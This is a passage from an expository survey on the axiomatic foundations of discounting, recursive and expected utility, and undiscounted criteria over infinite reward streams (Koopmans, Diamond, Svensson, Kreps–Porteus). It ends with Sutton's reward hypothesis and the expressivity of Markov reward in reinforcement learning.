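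Recursive utility answers only part of this objection. The economist John Hicks complained in 1965 that under a discounted sum, the amount a person would give up today for more consumption in some later period doesn't depend on her plans for the periods around it. Giving up the stronger independence condition allows the discount to vary, and the amount then does depend on those plans, because consumption in the intervening periods changes the weight of whatever comes later. But the recursion still leaves no room for the diner's taste for variety. Her plans for tomorrow affect today's utility only through the single number U(x), and the better restaurant tonight is the one with the higher u, whatever that number is.

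She could try to restore independence by changing the description of a meal, so that "Thai after Italian" and "Thai after Thai" count as different kinds of consumption. The robot's owner can make her reward Markov in the same way. But in Koopmans's framework any level of consumption may follow any other, and the proofs depend on swapping first periods and continuations freely. "Thai after Italian" can't follow a Thai meal, so many of the streams the proofs compare would no longer exist.

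### What reinforcement learning still needs

The same restriction matters for an agent in an environment, because each transition must start in the state where the last one ended. A robot that has crashed beyond repair can't deliver a parcel on its next step, so an axiom that compares continuations after a crash with continuations after a delivery may refer to histories that can't occur.

Koopmans's framework also has no actions. A consumer compares complete streams, whereas an agent chooses step by step as it learns what has happened. Pitis argues that adding lotteries over finished streams isn't enough to fill this gap. A finished stream doesn't show what the agent risked along the way, such as a dangerous region it narrowly avoided, and an agent never faces a choice between arbitrary lotteries of this kind.

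Without risk, the form of the recursion is also undetermined. On the scale V = −1/U, the lean-and-rich preferences have the aggregator 1.25V for a lean period but V/(0.5 − 10V) for a rich one, which is no longer a constant plus a multiple of V. Both versions rank streams with positive U identically, so choices between riskless streams can't distinguish them. Preferences over lotteries can, because they determine utility up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant.

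## Patience and equal treatment over infinite streams, 1965 to 2010

Koopmans's postulates imply some impatience, but one could instead require that no period count for more than any other. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, called discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928 and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination". He was thinking of future generations. Even a 1% discount per period reduces the weight on the utility of people 100 periods from now to about 37%, as Nakamura (2025) notes in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, points out that equal treatment of generations is formally the same condition as perfect patience in a single agent that runs forever.

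Raising the discount factor towards 1 does not solve the problem. In a forestry example from *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014), each of the first n generations gets a payoff of 0.1 while the forest grows. Each of the next n cuts at full capacity and gets 1, after which the forest is gone and everyone gets 0. Alternatively, every generation cuts sustainably and gets 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best plan exhausts the forest after 158 generations and is worth as much as a constant payoff of about 0.30. With a factor of 0.999, the best plan still exhausts the forest, but only after about 1,600 generations.

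Equal treatment has awkward consequences too. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered an investment by the first generation that brings benefits forever. Without discounting, the total benefit exceeds any finite loss, so the first generation ought to sacrifice almost everything. Arrow thought this demand was morally unacceptable. But both examples assume a ranking without discounting, which economists found hard to obtain.

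### Finite anonymity and strong Pareto

*Finite anonymity* is the condition that swapping the payoffs of finitely many periods leaves a stream equally good. For example, 1, 0, 0, 0, ... must be exactly as good as 0, 0, 1, 0, ..., no matter how late the 1 comes.

*Strong Pareto* requires that raising any period's payoff make the stream better. That is, x ≻ y if x_t ≥ y_t in every period t and x_t > y_t in at least one. Without such a condition, one could treat all periods equally by being indifferent between all streams.

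Anonymity is limited to finitely many swaps because full anonymity, which allows every rearrangement, would contradict strong Pareto. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, ... contains infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros. Changing one zero to a 1 leaves infinitely many of each, so some rearrangement of the original stream produces the new one, even though strong Pareto ranks the new one higher. Full anonymity would also make a world in which 99% of generations are well off exactly as good as one in which 1% are.

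### Diamond's theorem

In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965), the economist Peter Diamond proved that, for payoffs between 0 and 1, no complete and transitive ranking of streams satisfies finite anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity. He credited the result to Menahem Yaari. As in Koopmans's postulates, continuity depends on which streams count as close, and Diamond used two notions of closeness.

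Under the *product topology*, a sequence of streams approaches a limit if the payoff in each period does, even if later periods take much longer. Wyeth and Hutter require utilities over infinite histories to be continuous in this sense. Such continuity conflicts with the combination of finite anonymity and strong Pareto. Moving the 1 in 1, 0, 0, 0, ... one period later at each step gives a sequence of streams that are all equally good by finite anonymity. The sequence approaches 0, 0, 0, ..., because each period's payoff stays 0 once the 1 has moved past it. By continuity, a stream with a single 1 is then no better than a stream of zeros, which violates strong Pareto.

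The product topology arguably builds in impatience from the start, since under it a payoff in the remote future counts for almost nothing. Under the *sup metric*, which Koopmans used to measure closeness, a stream with a single 1 stays at distance 1 from the stream of zeros, however late the 1 comes. Diamond's theorem still holds under this metric, but it needs a different argument.

Let x be a stream that lists every fraction from 0 to 1 once, beginning with 0, and let x′ be the same stream with its first payoff raised to 1. The payoffs 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 in x can be rearranged among their eleven periods so that the first period gets 1 and each of the other ten gets 0.1 less than before. By finite anonymity, the new stream is exactly as good as x. It is also within 0.1 of x′. Using hundredths instead of tenths brings the rearranged stream within 0.01 of x′, and so on. Streams exactly as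 good as x therefore come arbitrarily close to x′, so by continuity x′ is exactly as good as x. This contradicts strong Pareto, which makes x′ strictly better.

The argument works because continuity treats a loss of 0.01 in each of 100 periods as a small change, even though the losses add up to 1. This makes continuity the easiest condition to give up. Lauwers calls it a rather technical condition and notes that it depends on an arbitrary choice of which streams count as close. If no two different streams are close, every ranking is continuous. Other choices can make the problem worse. *Equity, continuity, and myopia* (Shinotsuka, 1997) uses a third notion of closeness, the Mackey topology, and shows that the only strict preference that is continuous and treats periods equally is the trivial one, which never ranks any stream above another.

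### An ordering without a utility function

Svensson (1980) proved in *Equity Among Generations* that a complete and transitive ranking can satisfy finite anonymity and strong Pareto if it need not be continuous in the sup metric. The proof starts with the comparisons that these two conditions settle by themselves. Stream x ranks above y if finitely many swaps turn x into a stream that is at least as good as y in every period and better in at least one. This partial ranking is transitive but leaves almost all pairs undecided. By a lemma that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930, it can be extended to a complete ranking without reversing any of its strict comparisons. The lemma relies on the Axiom of Choice, the principle that one can select a member from each set in a collection of nonempty sets, even if the collection is infinite and there is no rule for selecting.

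In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no such ranking has a utility function, not even a discontinuous one. Their proof by contradiction uses only payoffs of 0 and 1.

Let q_1, q_2, q_3, ... be the rational numbers between 0 and 1 in some order. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream that has a 1 in period n if q_n < r and a 0 otherwise, and let y(r) be x(r) with its first 0 changed to a 1. By strong Pareto, W(y(r)) > W(x(r)), so there is an open interval between these two values.

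These intervals don't overlap. If r < s, the stream x(s) has ones wherever x(r) does, and also in the infinitely many periods whose rationals lie between r and s. The stream y(r) has only one more 1 than x(r). If that 1 falls in a period where x(s) has a 0, swapping it into one of those periods leaves y(r) equally good, by finite anonymity. After any such swap, x(s) has a 1 wherever y(r) does, and infinitely many more, so W(x(s)) > W(y(r)) and the whole interval for s lies above the interval for r.

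Each interval contains a rational number, and since the intervals don't overlap, different intervals contain different ones. There are as many intervals as real numbers between 0 and 1, which is uncountably many, but only countably many rationals, so W can't exist.

Since a return is a real number, the theorem rules out any formula for the return that is both perfectly patient and sensitive to every payoff over all infinite streams. The four expected utility axioms also imply that every outcome has a real-valued utility, so a person whose ranking of sure streams has both properties must violate at least one of those axioms when she ranks lotteries over streams.

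### Why nobody can describe the ordering

Svensson's ranking is hard to use because there can be no explicit description of how it ranks any two given streams. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured this in 2003, and Zame and Luc Lauwers independently confirmed it.

Zame's argument is easiest to follow when a separate fair coin toss sets each period of two streams, x and y, to zero or one. By finite anonymity, reordering finitely many of the tosses never changes which stream is better, so the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law implies that the probability of x being strictly better is 0 or 1. By symmetry, y has the same probability of being strictly better. The two probabilities can't both be 1, so both are 0, and the streams are almost certainly equally good.

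Reversing the first toss of x gives a stream that is just as random as the original, so it is also almost certainly as good as y, and therefore as good as x. But strong Pareto makes it strictly better or worse than x. The contradiction is resolved because the set of pairs for which x is strictly better is *nonmeasurable*, meaning too irregular for probability theory to assign it a probability.

In 1970, Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. The model satisfies the standard Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and the Axiom of Dependent Choice, a weaker form of the Axiom of Choice that is enough for almost all of formal economics. No ranking in this model meets both conditions, so nobody can prove from those axioms that one exists. Even with the full Axiom of Choice, nobody can define a particular ranking and prove that it meets both conditions.

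Zame also claimed that any such ranking must be indifferent between almost all pairs of streams. Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, disprove this by slightly changing Svensson's construction to obtain a ranking that strictly ranks almost all pairs. Zame wrongly assumed that if two sets each contain no measurable subset of positive measure, then neither does their union. The assumption does hold for measurable sets, and the other theorems need only that case, so they stand.

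Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, uses a weaker form of Pareto, in which a gain has to count only if it occurs in infinitely many periods. The proof associates two streams with every infinite set of dates. The first stream has ones from the first date until just before the second, from the third until just before the fourth, and so on, and the other stream has ones in the gaps. The dates 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, ... give

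A = 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, ...
B = 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, ...

Dropping date 1 makes B the first stream and A without its initial 1 the second. If the ranking puts B above A, the first stream was worse before the change and is better after it. Lauwers shows that dropping some dates can always reverse the result in this way, even when the two streams are tied. The ranking therefore divides the infinite sets of dates into two classes, and every infinite set has infinite subsets in both.

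Such a division is called a non-Ramsey set, and proving that one exists also takes more than the Axiom of Dependent Choice. The name comes from Frank Ramsey's theorem, under which no similar division exists for pairs of dates or for groups of any fixed finite size. Ramsey published the theorem in 1928, the same year he argued against discounting.

### Average reward and overtaking

Criteria that people can apply without discounting must therefore give up something else. The most common one in reinforcement learning is the *average reward*, the long-run average payoff per period. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) traces its use in decision processes to Ronald Howard in 1960. Changes in finitely many periods don't affect the average, so it satisfies finite anonymity but violates strong Pareto. A robot that delivers a thousand parcels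 and then waits forever has an average reward of 0, the same as one that never delivers anything.

Average reward is also a limit of discounted reward. If a stream has a long-run average, its discounted sum multiplied by 1 − γ approaches that average as the discount factor γ approaches 1, a result that Nakamura attributes to Georg Frobenius in 1880. A single delivery adds a positive amount to this scaled sum for any fixed γ between 0 and 1, but that amount approaches 0 as γ approaches 1.

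The *overtaking criterion*, which Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965, compares running totals instead. One stream is better than another if, from some period on, its total stays larger by some margin. Bowling and colleagues use a similar idea when they ask which of two policies is eventually preferred. The criterion satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto, because reordering finitely many periods stops affecting the totals once those periods have passed, while a gain in one period stays in the total forever.

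But it is incomplete. A and B above have the following running totals:

| Periods | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Total of B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A leads after 1, 5, 9, ... periods, B leads after 3, 7, 11, ... periods, and they are level after every even number of periods. Neither permanently overtakes the other, so the criterion doesn't rank one above the other, and it doesn't treat them as equally good either.

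One could complete the overtaking criterion by deciding which sets of horizons are decisive. For A and B, exactly one of three sets would have to be decisive: the horizons at which A leads, those at which B leads, or those at which they are level. Mathematicians call a consistent collection of such decisions for all sets of horizons a free ultrafilter, but proving that one exists again requires a form of the Axiom of Choice, and nobody can describe one. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, also proved that no real-valued function preserves the overtaking criterion's rankings, whatever notion of closeness one uses.

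Incomparable streams arise even in very small decision processes. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision problems* (Jonsson, 2017) describes one with three states, in which only the first choice matters. One action leads to the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, ... and the other to c, 2, 0, 2, 0, .... The first action's lead in total reward alternates between 2 − c and −c. If c is between 0 and 2, the lead keeps changing sign, and no policy is optimal under the overtaking criterion. The average-reward criterion rates the two actions equally whatever the value of c, so it allows the agent to choose the first action even if c is a million.

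*Average overtaking*, which Arthur Veinott introduced in the 1960s, averages the lead over time. In this example the average lead is 1 − c, so the first action is optimal exactly when c is at most 1. The lead of A over B repeats the cycle 1, 0, −1, 0, which averages 0, so A and B tie.

Jonsson derives the average overtaking criterion from five axioms. Three are strong Pareto, finite anonymity and Koopmans's stationarity. The fourth requires that adding the same stream of rewards to both sides not change a comparison. The fifth requires that a stream not rank below another if it is strictly better at every sufficiently long finite horizon. The result applies to decision processes with finitely many states and actions, and to policies that always respond to a given state in the same way. If a policy is optimal among these under any ranking that satisfies the axioms, it is also optimal among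 them under average overtaking.

Average overtaking ranks every pair of reward streams that such policies produce. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because these streams are unusually regular. Each is the sum of a repeating pattern and a remainder that quickly shrinks to zero, whereas Basu and Mitra's proof relies on streams built from an arbitrary list of the rationals.

Average overtaking still isn't a return, because it compares long-run averages first and uses the lead only to break ties, so any increase in the average, however small, outweighs any one-off gain. But within a single finite decision process, an ordinary discounted return can lead to the same behaviour. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that some policy is optimal for every discount factor above a critical value, and such a policy is also optimal under average overtaking. The critical value depends on the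 process, and the forestry example shows that no single discount factor below 1 is high enough for every problem.

| Criterion | Ranks all pairs? | Finite anonymity | Strong Pareto | Explicit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Average reward | if the averages exist | yes | no | yes |
| Overtaking | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Average overtaking | for the policies just described | yes | yes | yes |
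| Svensson's ordering | yes | yes | yes | no |

Even average overtaking is slightly impatient. It ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, ... above 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., because the lead alternates between 1 and 0 and averages one half. A more demanding condition, *fixed-step anonymity*, would make these two streams equally good by allowing infinitely many swaps, provided that they stay within consecutive blocks of equal length. Lauwers shows that this condition conflicts with strong Pareto and stationarity together. Let

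a = 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...
b = 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...
c = 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...

Let a be the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, .... Swapping its first two entries gives b = 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., and swapping the entries within every successive pair gives c = 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., so all three are equally good. Both b and c begin with 0, so by stationarity, removing that 0 leaves two equally good streams, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 1, 0, 1, 0, .... The second is a, which is as good as c, so the first is also as good as c. But the first is c with its initial 0 raised to 1, so by strong Pareto it is better than c, which is a contradiction.

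### Undiscounted criteria since 2010

Much of the recent work keeps anonymity and completeness but weakens Pareto. Under one weaker version, a stream must rank above another if it pays more in every period. Ranking streams by their worst payoff satisfies this condition if payoffs are non-negative whole numbers, but not if they can be any number between 0 and 1. For example, 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... pays more than 0, 0, 0, ... in every period, but the two streams tie because the first gets arbitrarily close to 0. Zame's theorem also covers this weaker condition, so no explicit rule satisfies all three conditions for payoffs between 0 and 1.

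Nakamura uses a still weaker condition, which requires one stream to rank above another if it is better in every period by at least some fixed amount. This condition is compatible with finite anonymity and with continuity in the sup metric. Nakamura adds axioms relating rankings over long finite horizons to the ranking of infinite streams, and a limited form of additivity, under which adding the same amount to one period of both streams doesn't change how they rank. On streams that have a long-run average, only the ranking by that average satisfies these axioms. Marcus Pivato in 2022, and Chen Li and Peter Wakker in 2024, had derived the same criterion from a condition that the periods in which two streams agree don't affect how they rank.

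Not every stream has a long-run average. If a robot earns 1 for one period, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, and so on with blocks that double in length, its running average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. Nakamura shows that the ranking extends to all bounded streams, but in more than one way. With full additivity, the axioms bound each stream's value above and below but do not always determine it. Additive extensions exist by the Hahn–Banach theorem, whose proof uses the Axiom of Choice.

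Other researchers are still looking for the strongest form of sensitivity that an anonymous real-valued function can have, and two papers from October 2026 report new possibilities. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* weakens the requirement that a stream rank higher when every period improves. *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance* settles an open question about functions that also satisfy stationarity.

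## Adding risk to time preference, 1975 to 1983

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had axiomatized preferences under risk and Koopmans preferences over time, but neither set of axioms covered both. Economists and operations researchers combined the two between 1975 and 1983. Matthew Sobel showed in 1975 how much planning one can do with a ranking alone. Richard Meyer in 1976 and Larry Epstein in 1983 each derived the affine recursion, which reappears in the later theorems about reward. Kreps and Porteus's *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (1978) described reasonable preferences to which these derivations don't apply.

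### Planning with a ranking alone

Dynamic programming solves a multi-step problem by working backwards from the value of the remaining steps. Most models at the time attached a numerical reward to every step. L. G. Mitten had replaced these rewards with a ranking of outcomes in problems of fixed length, and Sobel extended this approach to infinite horizons. Sobel proved that if an optimal policy exists, some optimal policy always responds the same way to a given state.

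Pitis gives a similar proof that needs no rewards. Let Π be a plan that is optimal from every state, and let π be the rule it follows on its first step. Because Π is optimal from every state, restarting it after that step is at least as good as continuing with the rest of it. If preferences are dynamically consistent, so that the agent ranks plans the same way in advance as when the time comes, then "follow π once, then start Π" is at least as good as Π. Repeating the argument shows the same for "follow π twice, then start Π", and so on. With a continuity condition, following π forever is also at least as good as Π.

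### Deriving the affine recursion

A similar consistency condition produces rewards and discounts when the ranking also satisfies the four expected utility axioms. Let t·h be the history that begins with t and continues with h, and let t·A be the lottery that begins with t for certain and continues with a history drawn from A. Here t can be a transition or, as in Epstein's work, one period's consumption. Suppose that, for all t, A and B,

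A ≽ B if and only if t·A ≽ t·B.

This is Koopmans's stationarity with lotteries in place of sure streams.

The expected utility axioms provide a function u whose averages represent the ranking. Hold t fixed and define a second function by v(h) = u(t·h). The average of v over A is the utility of t·A, so v gives A a higher average than B exactly when t·A is better than t·B. By stationarity, this happens exactly when A is better than B. The averages of u and v therefore represent the same ranking, and two such functions can differ only by a positive affine transformation. So v(h) is a constant plus a positive multiple of u(h). Both numbers may depend on t, which gives

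u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Conversely, any ranking with such a utility is stationary, because putting t in front of two lotteries multiplies the difference between their utilities by the positive number γ(t).

The lean-and-rich example illustrates why the relation must be a straight line. For the person in it, rich forever has a utility of 20 and lean forever has a utility of 0. The stream "lean, rich, then lean forever" has a utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so she is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 40% chance of rich forever and a 60% chance of lean forever. By stationarity, she is still indifferent if a rich period is added to the start of every stream. The added period leaves the utility of rich forever at 20 but raises that of lean forever to 10, so the sure stream must now have a utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14. The recursion also gives 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 14.

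Koopmans's riskless condition is much weaker. Suppose a more cautious person ranks sure streams in the same way but judges lotteries by the average of √U. The sure stream has a value of √8 ≈ 2.83, while an even chance of rich forever or lean forever averages 2.24, so she prefers the sure stream. If a rich period is added to the front of both options, the sure stream has a value of √14 ≈ 3.74 and the gamble averages 3.82, so she switches to the gamble. She violates stationarity for lotteries even though she satisfies it for sure streams.

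Kochov (2015), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility*, expresses the condition in terms of the order of two steps, putting the first period in front of each possible future and averaging over the futures. Stationarity requires both orders to give the same result, and under expected utility they do so only if the recursion is affine. Most of Koopmans's stationary rankings have no affine recursion on any utility scale. Someone with such a ranking can't satisfy both expected utility and stationarity for lotteries, whatever her attitude to risk. Kochov also proves that when an affine recursion exists and consumption varies continuously, the ranking of sure streams alone determines γ(t) uniquely.

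### What would make the discount constant

The derivation treats each t separately, so it doesn't relate the discount after one transition to the discount after another. Applying the recursion repeatedly gives

r(t1) + γ(t1)r(t2) + γ(t1)γ(t2)r(t3) + ...

Each reward is multiplied by the discounts of all the transitions before it. The survey *Behavior under risk* (Epstein, 1992) also gives a version for people whose tastes depend on their past consumption, where r and γ also depend on that consumption.

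A discount of this kind need not express impatience. Suppose a robot's owner cares only about the total number of parcels it delivers, and that n parcels have a utility of 1 − 0.9^n. One more delivery at the start changes this to

1 − 0.9^(n+1) = 0.1 + 0.9(1 − 0.9^n),

so a delivery has a reward of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9, while a wait has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. She doesn't mind when the deliveries happen, since "deliver, wait" and "wait, deliver" both have a utility of 0.1. The 0.9 expresses her caution about the total. She prefers ten parcels for certain, with a utility of 0.65, to an even chance of none or 21, which averages 0.45.

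A constant discount requires a further condition on preferences. One such condition concerns how luck in the present goes together with luck in the future. Compare these two lotteries in the lean-and-rich example:

| Lottery | If heads | If tails | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | rich forever (20) | lean forever (0) | 10 |
| Hedged | rich, then lean forever (10) | lean, then rich forever (16) | 13 |

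Both lotteries give an even chance of a rich first period and an even chance of a rich future. They differ only in whether the two come together. The person prefers the hedged lottery because the future counts for more after a lean period. In general, for first periods a and b and continuations g and h, the hedged lottery exceeds the matched one by

½(γ(b) − γ(a))(u(g) − u(h)).

She is indifferent between all such pairs of lotteries if and only if γ is the same for every first period. Kochov calls a preference for negatively correlated bets in different periods *intertemporal hedging*.

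### Why Meyer and Epstein limited the discount to 1

So far γ(t) only has to be positive. Meyer and Epstein concluded that it can't exceed 1. According to Pitis, they assumed that utilities are bounded and that people have preferences over arbitrary streams, including streams that repeat one transition many times.

If the utility function is bounded, γ(t) cannot be greater than 1. Putting t in front of two continuations with different utilities multiplies the gap between them by γ(t), and doing so n times multiplies it by γ(t)^n. If γ(t) were 1.1, a gap of 1 would grow to about 117 after 50 repetitions and about 13,800 after 100, and would eventually exceed any bound.

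This argument allows a discount of exactly 1 only if r(t) is 0, since otherwise n repetitions would add n·r(t). Kochov assumes that utility is continuous in the product topology and obtains discounts strictly below 1. A discount of 1 would violate that continuity because it would preserve the gap between two continuations however long they were delayed.

Assuming bounded utilities excludes some coherent preferences over finite histories. Suppose the owner who cares about the total also counts a lost parcel as minus one delivery. A loss then has a discount of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. Her ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms and stationarity, but fifty losses in a row have a utility of about −193, and further losses lower it without limit. Pitis rejects the other assumption, arguing that some transitions can't repeat, and so allows discounts above 1.

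### Wanting to know sooner

The derivation also assumes that a person cares only about the probabilities of the possible histories, not about when she learns which one she will get. Kreps and Porteus dropped this assumption by replacing ordinary lotteries with *temporal lotteries*, which also specify when each uncertainty resolves. A temporal lottery consists of what happens now and a lottery over the temporal lotteries that could begin in the next period.

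Suppose a woman has taken an exam that decides whether she will start a good job or a dull one next year. The examiners can tell her the result today or on the day she starts. She can't change her spending or plans in the meantime, but she would still rather know today.

Suppose the good job is worth 3 next year and the dull job 1, each has probability one half, and a future worth k next year is worth k² to her today. If she learns the result today, she has an even chance of 9 or 1, which averages 5. If she learns it next year, she averages 3 and 1 first, getting 2, and then squares the average, getting 4. She therefore prefers to know today. With √k instead of k², she would prefer to wait, and if today's value were a linear function of k, she would be indifferent.

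A utility function defined on what she consumes can't represent this wish, because both options give her the same two consumption histories with the same probabilities. Adding the date of the examiners' letter to the history doesn't solve the problem. If the probability of the good job is p, early news is worth

9p + (1 − p) − (1 + 2p)² = 4p(1 − p)

to her. This is 0 if she is certain of the result and greatest if p is one half. Under expected utility over dated histories, early news would be worth p times the benefit of an early letter when she gets the good job, plus 1 − p times the benefit when she gets the dull one. Someone who doesn't care about the date of a letter whose contents she already knows must set both benefits to 0, so early news is worth nothing to her at any p. Her wish depends on what else could have happened, which a history doesn't record.

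Chew and Epstein (1990), in *Nonexpected Utility Preferences in a Temporal Framework*, link timing indifference to the *reduction of compound lotteries*, the principle that a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries is as good as a single lottery with the same overall probabilities. They describe this principle, together with independence, as a cornerstone of expected utility theory.

Economists had a practical reason to give up indifference to the timing of news. In the standard model, a person maximizes the expected discounted sum of c^ρ/ρ, where c is consumption and ρ is less than 1 and not 0. As Epstein explains, her aversion to risk is then 1 − ρ and her willingness to shift consumption between periods is 1/(1 − ρ). Both depend only on ρ, so someone who strongly dislikes gambling must also strongly dislike consumption that rises and falls predictably. Recursions of the Kreps–Porteus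 kind can separate the two attitudes, but they generally make the timing of news matter.

The size of that effect is disputed. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) recount a 2014 argument by Epstein, Emmanuel Farhi and Tomasz Strzalecki that, with the parameters usual in finance and macroeconomics, these models imply that people would pay implausibly large amounts for early news about their consumption. *On Monotone Recursive Preferences* (Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand, 2017) also requires monotonicity, which means that a person must find one plan at least as good as another if it gives at least as good a stream however chance turns out. The affine recursion with a variable discount satisfies this condition, but several of the models that economists use to separate the two attitudes do not.

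### Discounted money and attitudes to risk

The affine recursion derives its rewards from preferences over lotteries. In applications, people often start instead with a physical quantity, such as money or energy, and discount that. Sobel investigated in 2013 what this practice assumes about risk. He considered rankings of random sequences of such quantities and imposed four axioms:

- The ranking is complete and transitive.
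- It is continuous.
- It is not indifferent between everything.
- It satisfies an unusual condition called *decomposition*.

Together these imply that there are unique discount factors and that the person ranks the sequences by their present values, or discounted totals. If the ranking also has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, that function must be affine, so the person is *risk neutral*, meaning she cares only about the average present value. An even chance of €0 or €200 is then as good to her as €100 for certain.

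A simpler and more demanding condition on adding payoffs can rule out all aversion to risk. Suppose that adding the same random payoff to two options never changes how a person ranks them. Let X be a bet that pays her €100 if a fair coin lands heads and costs her €100 if it lands tails. The opposite bet, −X, has the same chances of the same payoffs, so she is indifferent between X and −X. Adding X to both makes her indifferent between 2X and no bet, so she doesn't mind a fair bet with €200 at stake. The same reasoning applies to any stake.

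In *Preferences, Risk Neutrality and Risk-Sensitive Mdps*, Alexander and Sobel separate discounting from risk neutrality. Under the four axioms, utility is a nondecreasing function applied to a linear one. One can take the utility itself to be linear if and only if the converse of decomposition also holds. If it doesn't, a person can discount without being risk neutral.

A designer who uses money or parcels directly as the reward and maximizes its expected discounted sum assumes risk neutrality in that quantity. The owner who prefers ten certain parcels to an even chance of none or 21 can't use a reward of 1 per parcel with no discounting, because an agent with that reward would take the gamble, which averages 10.5 parcels. With a reward of 0.1 per delivery and a discount of 0.9 after each one, the agent chooses the ten certain parcels.

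## Sutton's hypothesis and its competing readings, 2004 to 2021

Sutton put the reward hypothesis on a web page in 2004, about twenty years after Epstein derived the affine recursion. It states that all goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximizing the expected cumulative sum of a received scalar signal, the reward. The 2018 textbook by Sutton and Barto has almost the same sentence, but its notes credit Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, with suggesting the hypothesis. *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022), a set of lecture slides, attributes the wording to both Sutton and Littman.

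If the hypothesis is right, people designing an agent only have to choose suitable rewards and find algorithms that maximize them. In a guest lecture summarized in Bochman's *Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Littman jokes that traditional programming gives a man a fish, supervised learning teaches him to fish, and reinforcement learning gives him a need for fish and lets him figure out the rest. The textbook adds that a reward should express what the designer wants, not how to achieve it. For example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them and lose the game.

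John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence in 1998 as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Bowling and colleagues point out that under this definition, if the reward hypothesis is right and every goal amounts to maximizing reward, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose a similar-sounding hypothesis about what produces intelligence, that abilities such as perception and learning can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. Their proposal could be false even if every goal had a corresponding reward, and it could be true even if some goals had none, because maximizing the available rewards might still produce every ability.

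### What counts as a goal

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to do something. They separate the question of what a task is from the question of which signal can convey it to Bob. Reward answers only the second question, so whether it can convey every task depends on what counts as a task.

Suppose the task is one deterministic policy, which prescribes a single action in each state. Alice can then give Bob +1 whenever he takes the prescribed action and −1 whenever he doesn't. With a discount of 0.9, Bob's return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 if he always obeys. If he disobeys on the first step only, his return is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Every policy that disobeys in a state Bob might reach has an expected return below 10, so the prescribed behaviour is the only optimal one. Policies that differ from the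 prescribed one only in states Bob never reaches also have a return of 10, and Abel and colleagues count this tie as a failure.

The policy has to depend only on the current state. If Alice wants Bob to alternate between two roads, the reward can't be higher for the correct road each time unless the state records which one he took last. The policy also has to be deterministic. If she wants him to choose between the roads at random, no reward makes that better than both fixed choices, since the average of two returns can't exceed the larger one.

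This reward is a poor guide to what Alice wants. She has to know the right action in every state before she can write it, and it specifies exactly how Bob should behave, which the textbook advises against. Bowling and colleagues object that if goals are policies, intelligence involves little beyond carrying them out. The reward may also rank incorrect policies poorly against one another. Abel and colleagues discuss a small grid in which both a goal square and a fire square end the episode. An agent that stays at the start forever, when it should be moving, has an obedience return of −10. One that walks into the fire always gets a higher return, because ending the episode also ends the penalties.

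A less restrictive answer is that a task is a set of acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues say that a reward expresses the set if all acceptable policies have the same expected return from the start state and all others have a lower one. They also consider two other kinds of task, a ranking of policies and a ranking of histories of some fixed length, either of which may leave some pairs uncompared. Their main theorem is that, for each of the three kinds, some environment has a task that no Markov reward expresses. One example is a robot on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. Some tasks remain inexpressible even if Alice can also choose the discount factor.

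Abel and Ho informally restate the theorem as saying that *every* finite environment has an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. This is too strong, because in an environment with one state, a policy is just a choice of action, so a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for others expresses any set.

Inexpressible sets are nevertheless common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets for each of many settings, usually with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. Expressible sets became rarer as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Their algorithm takes a set and an environment and, in polynomial time, either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

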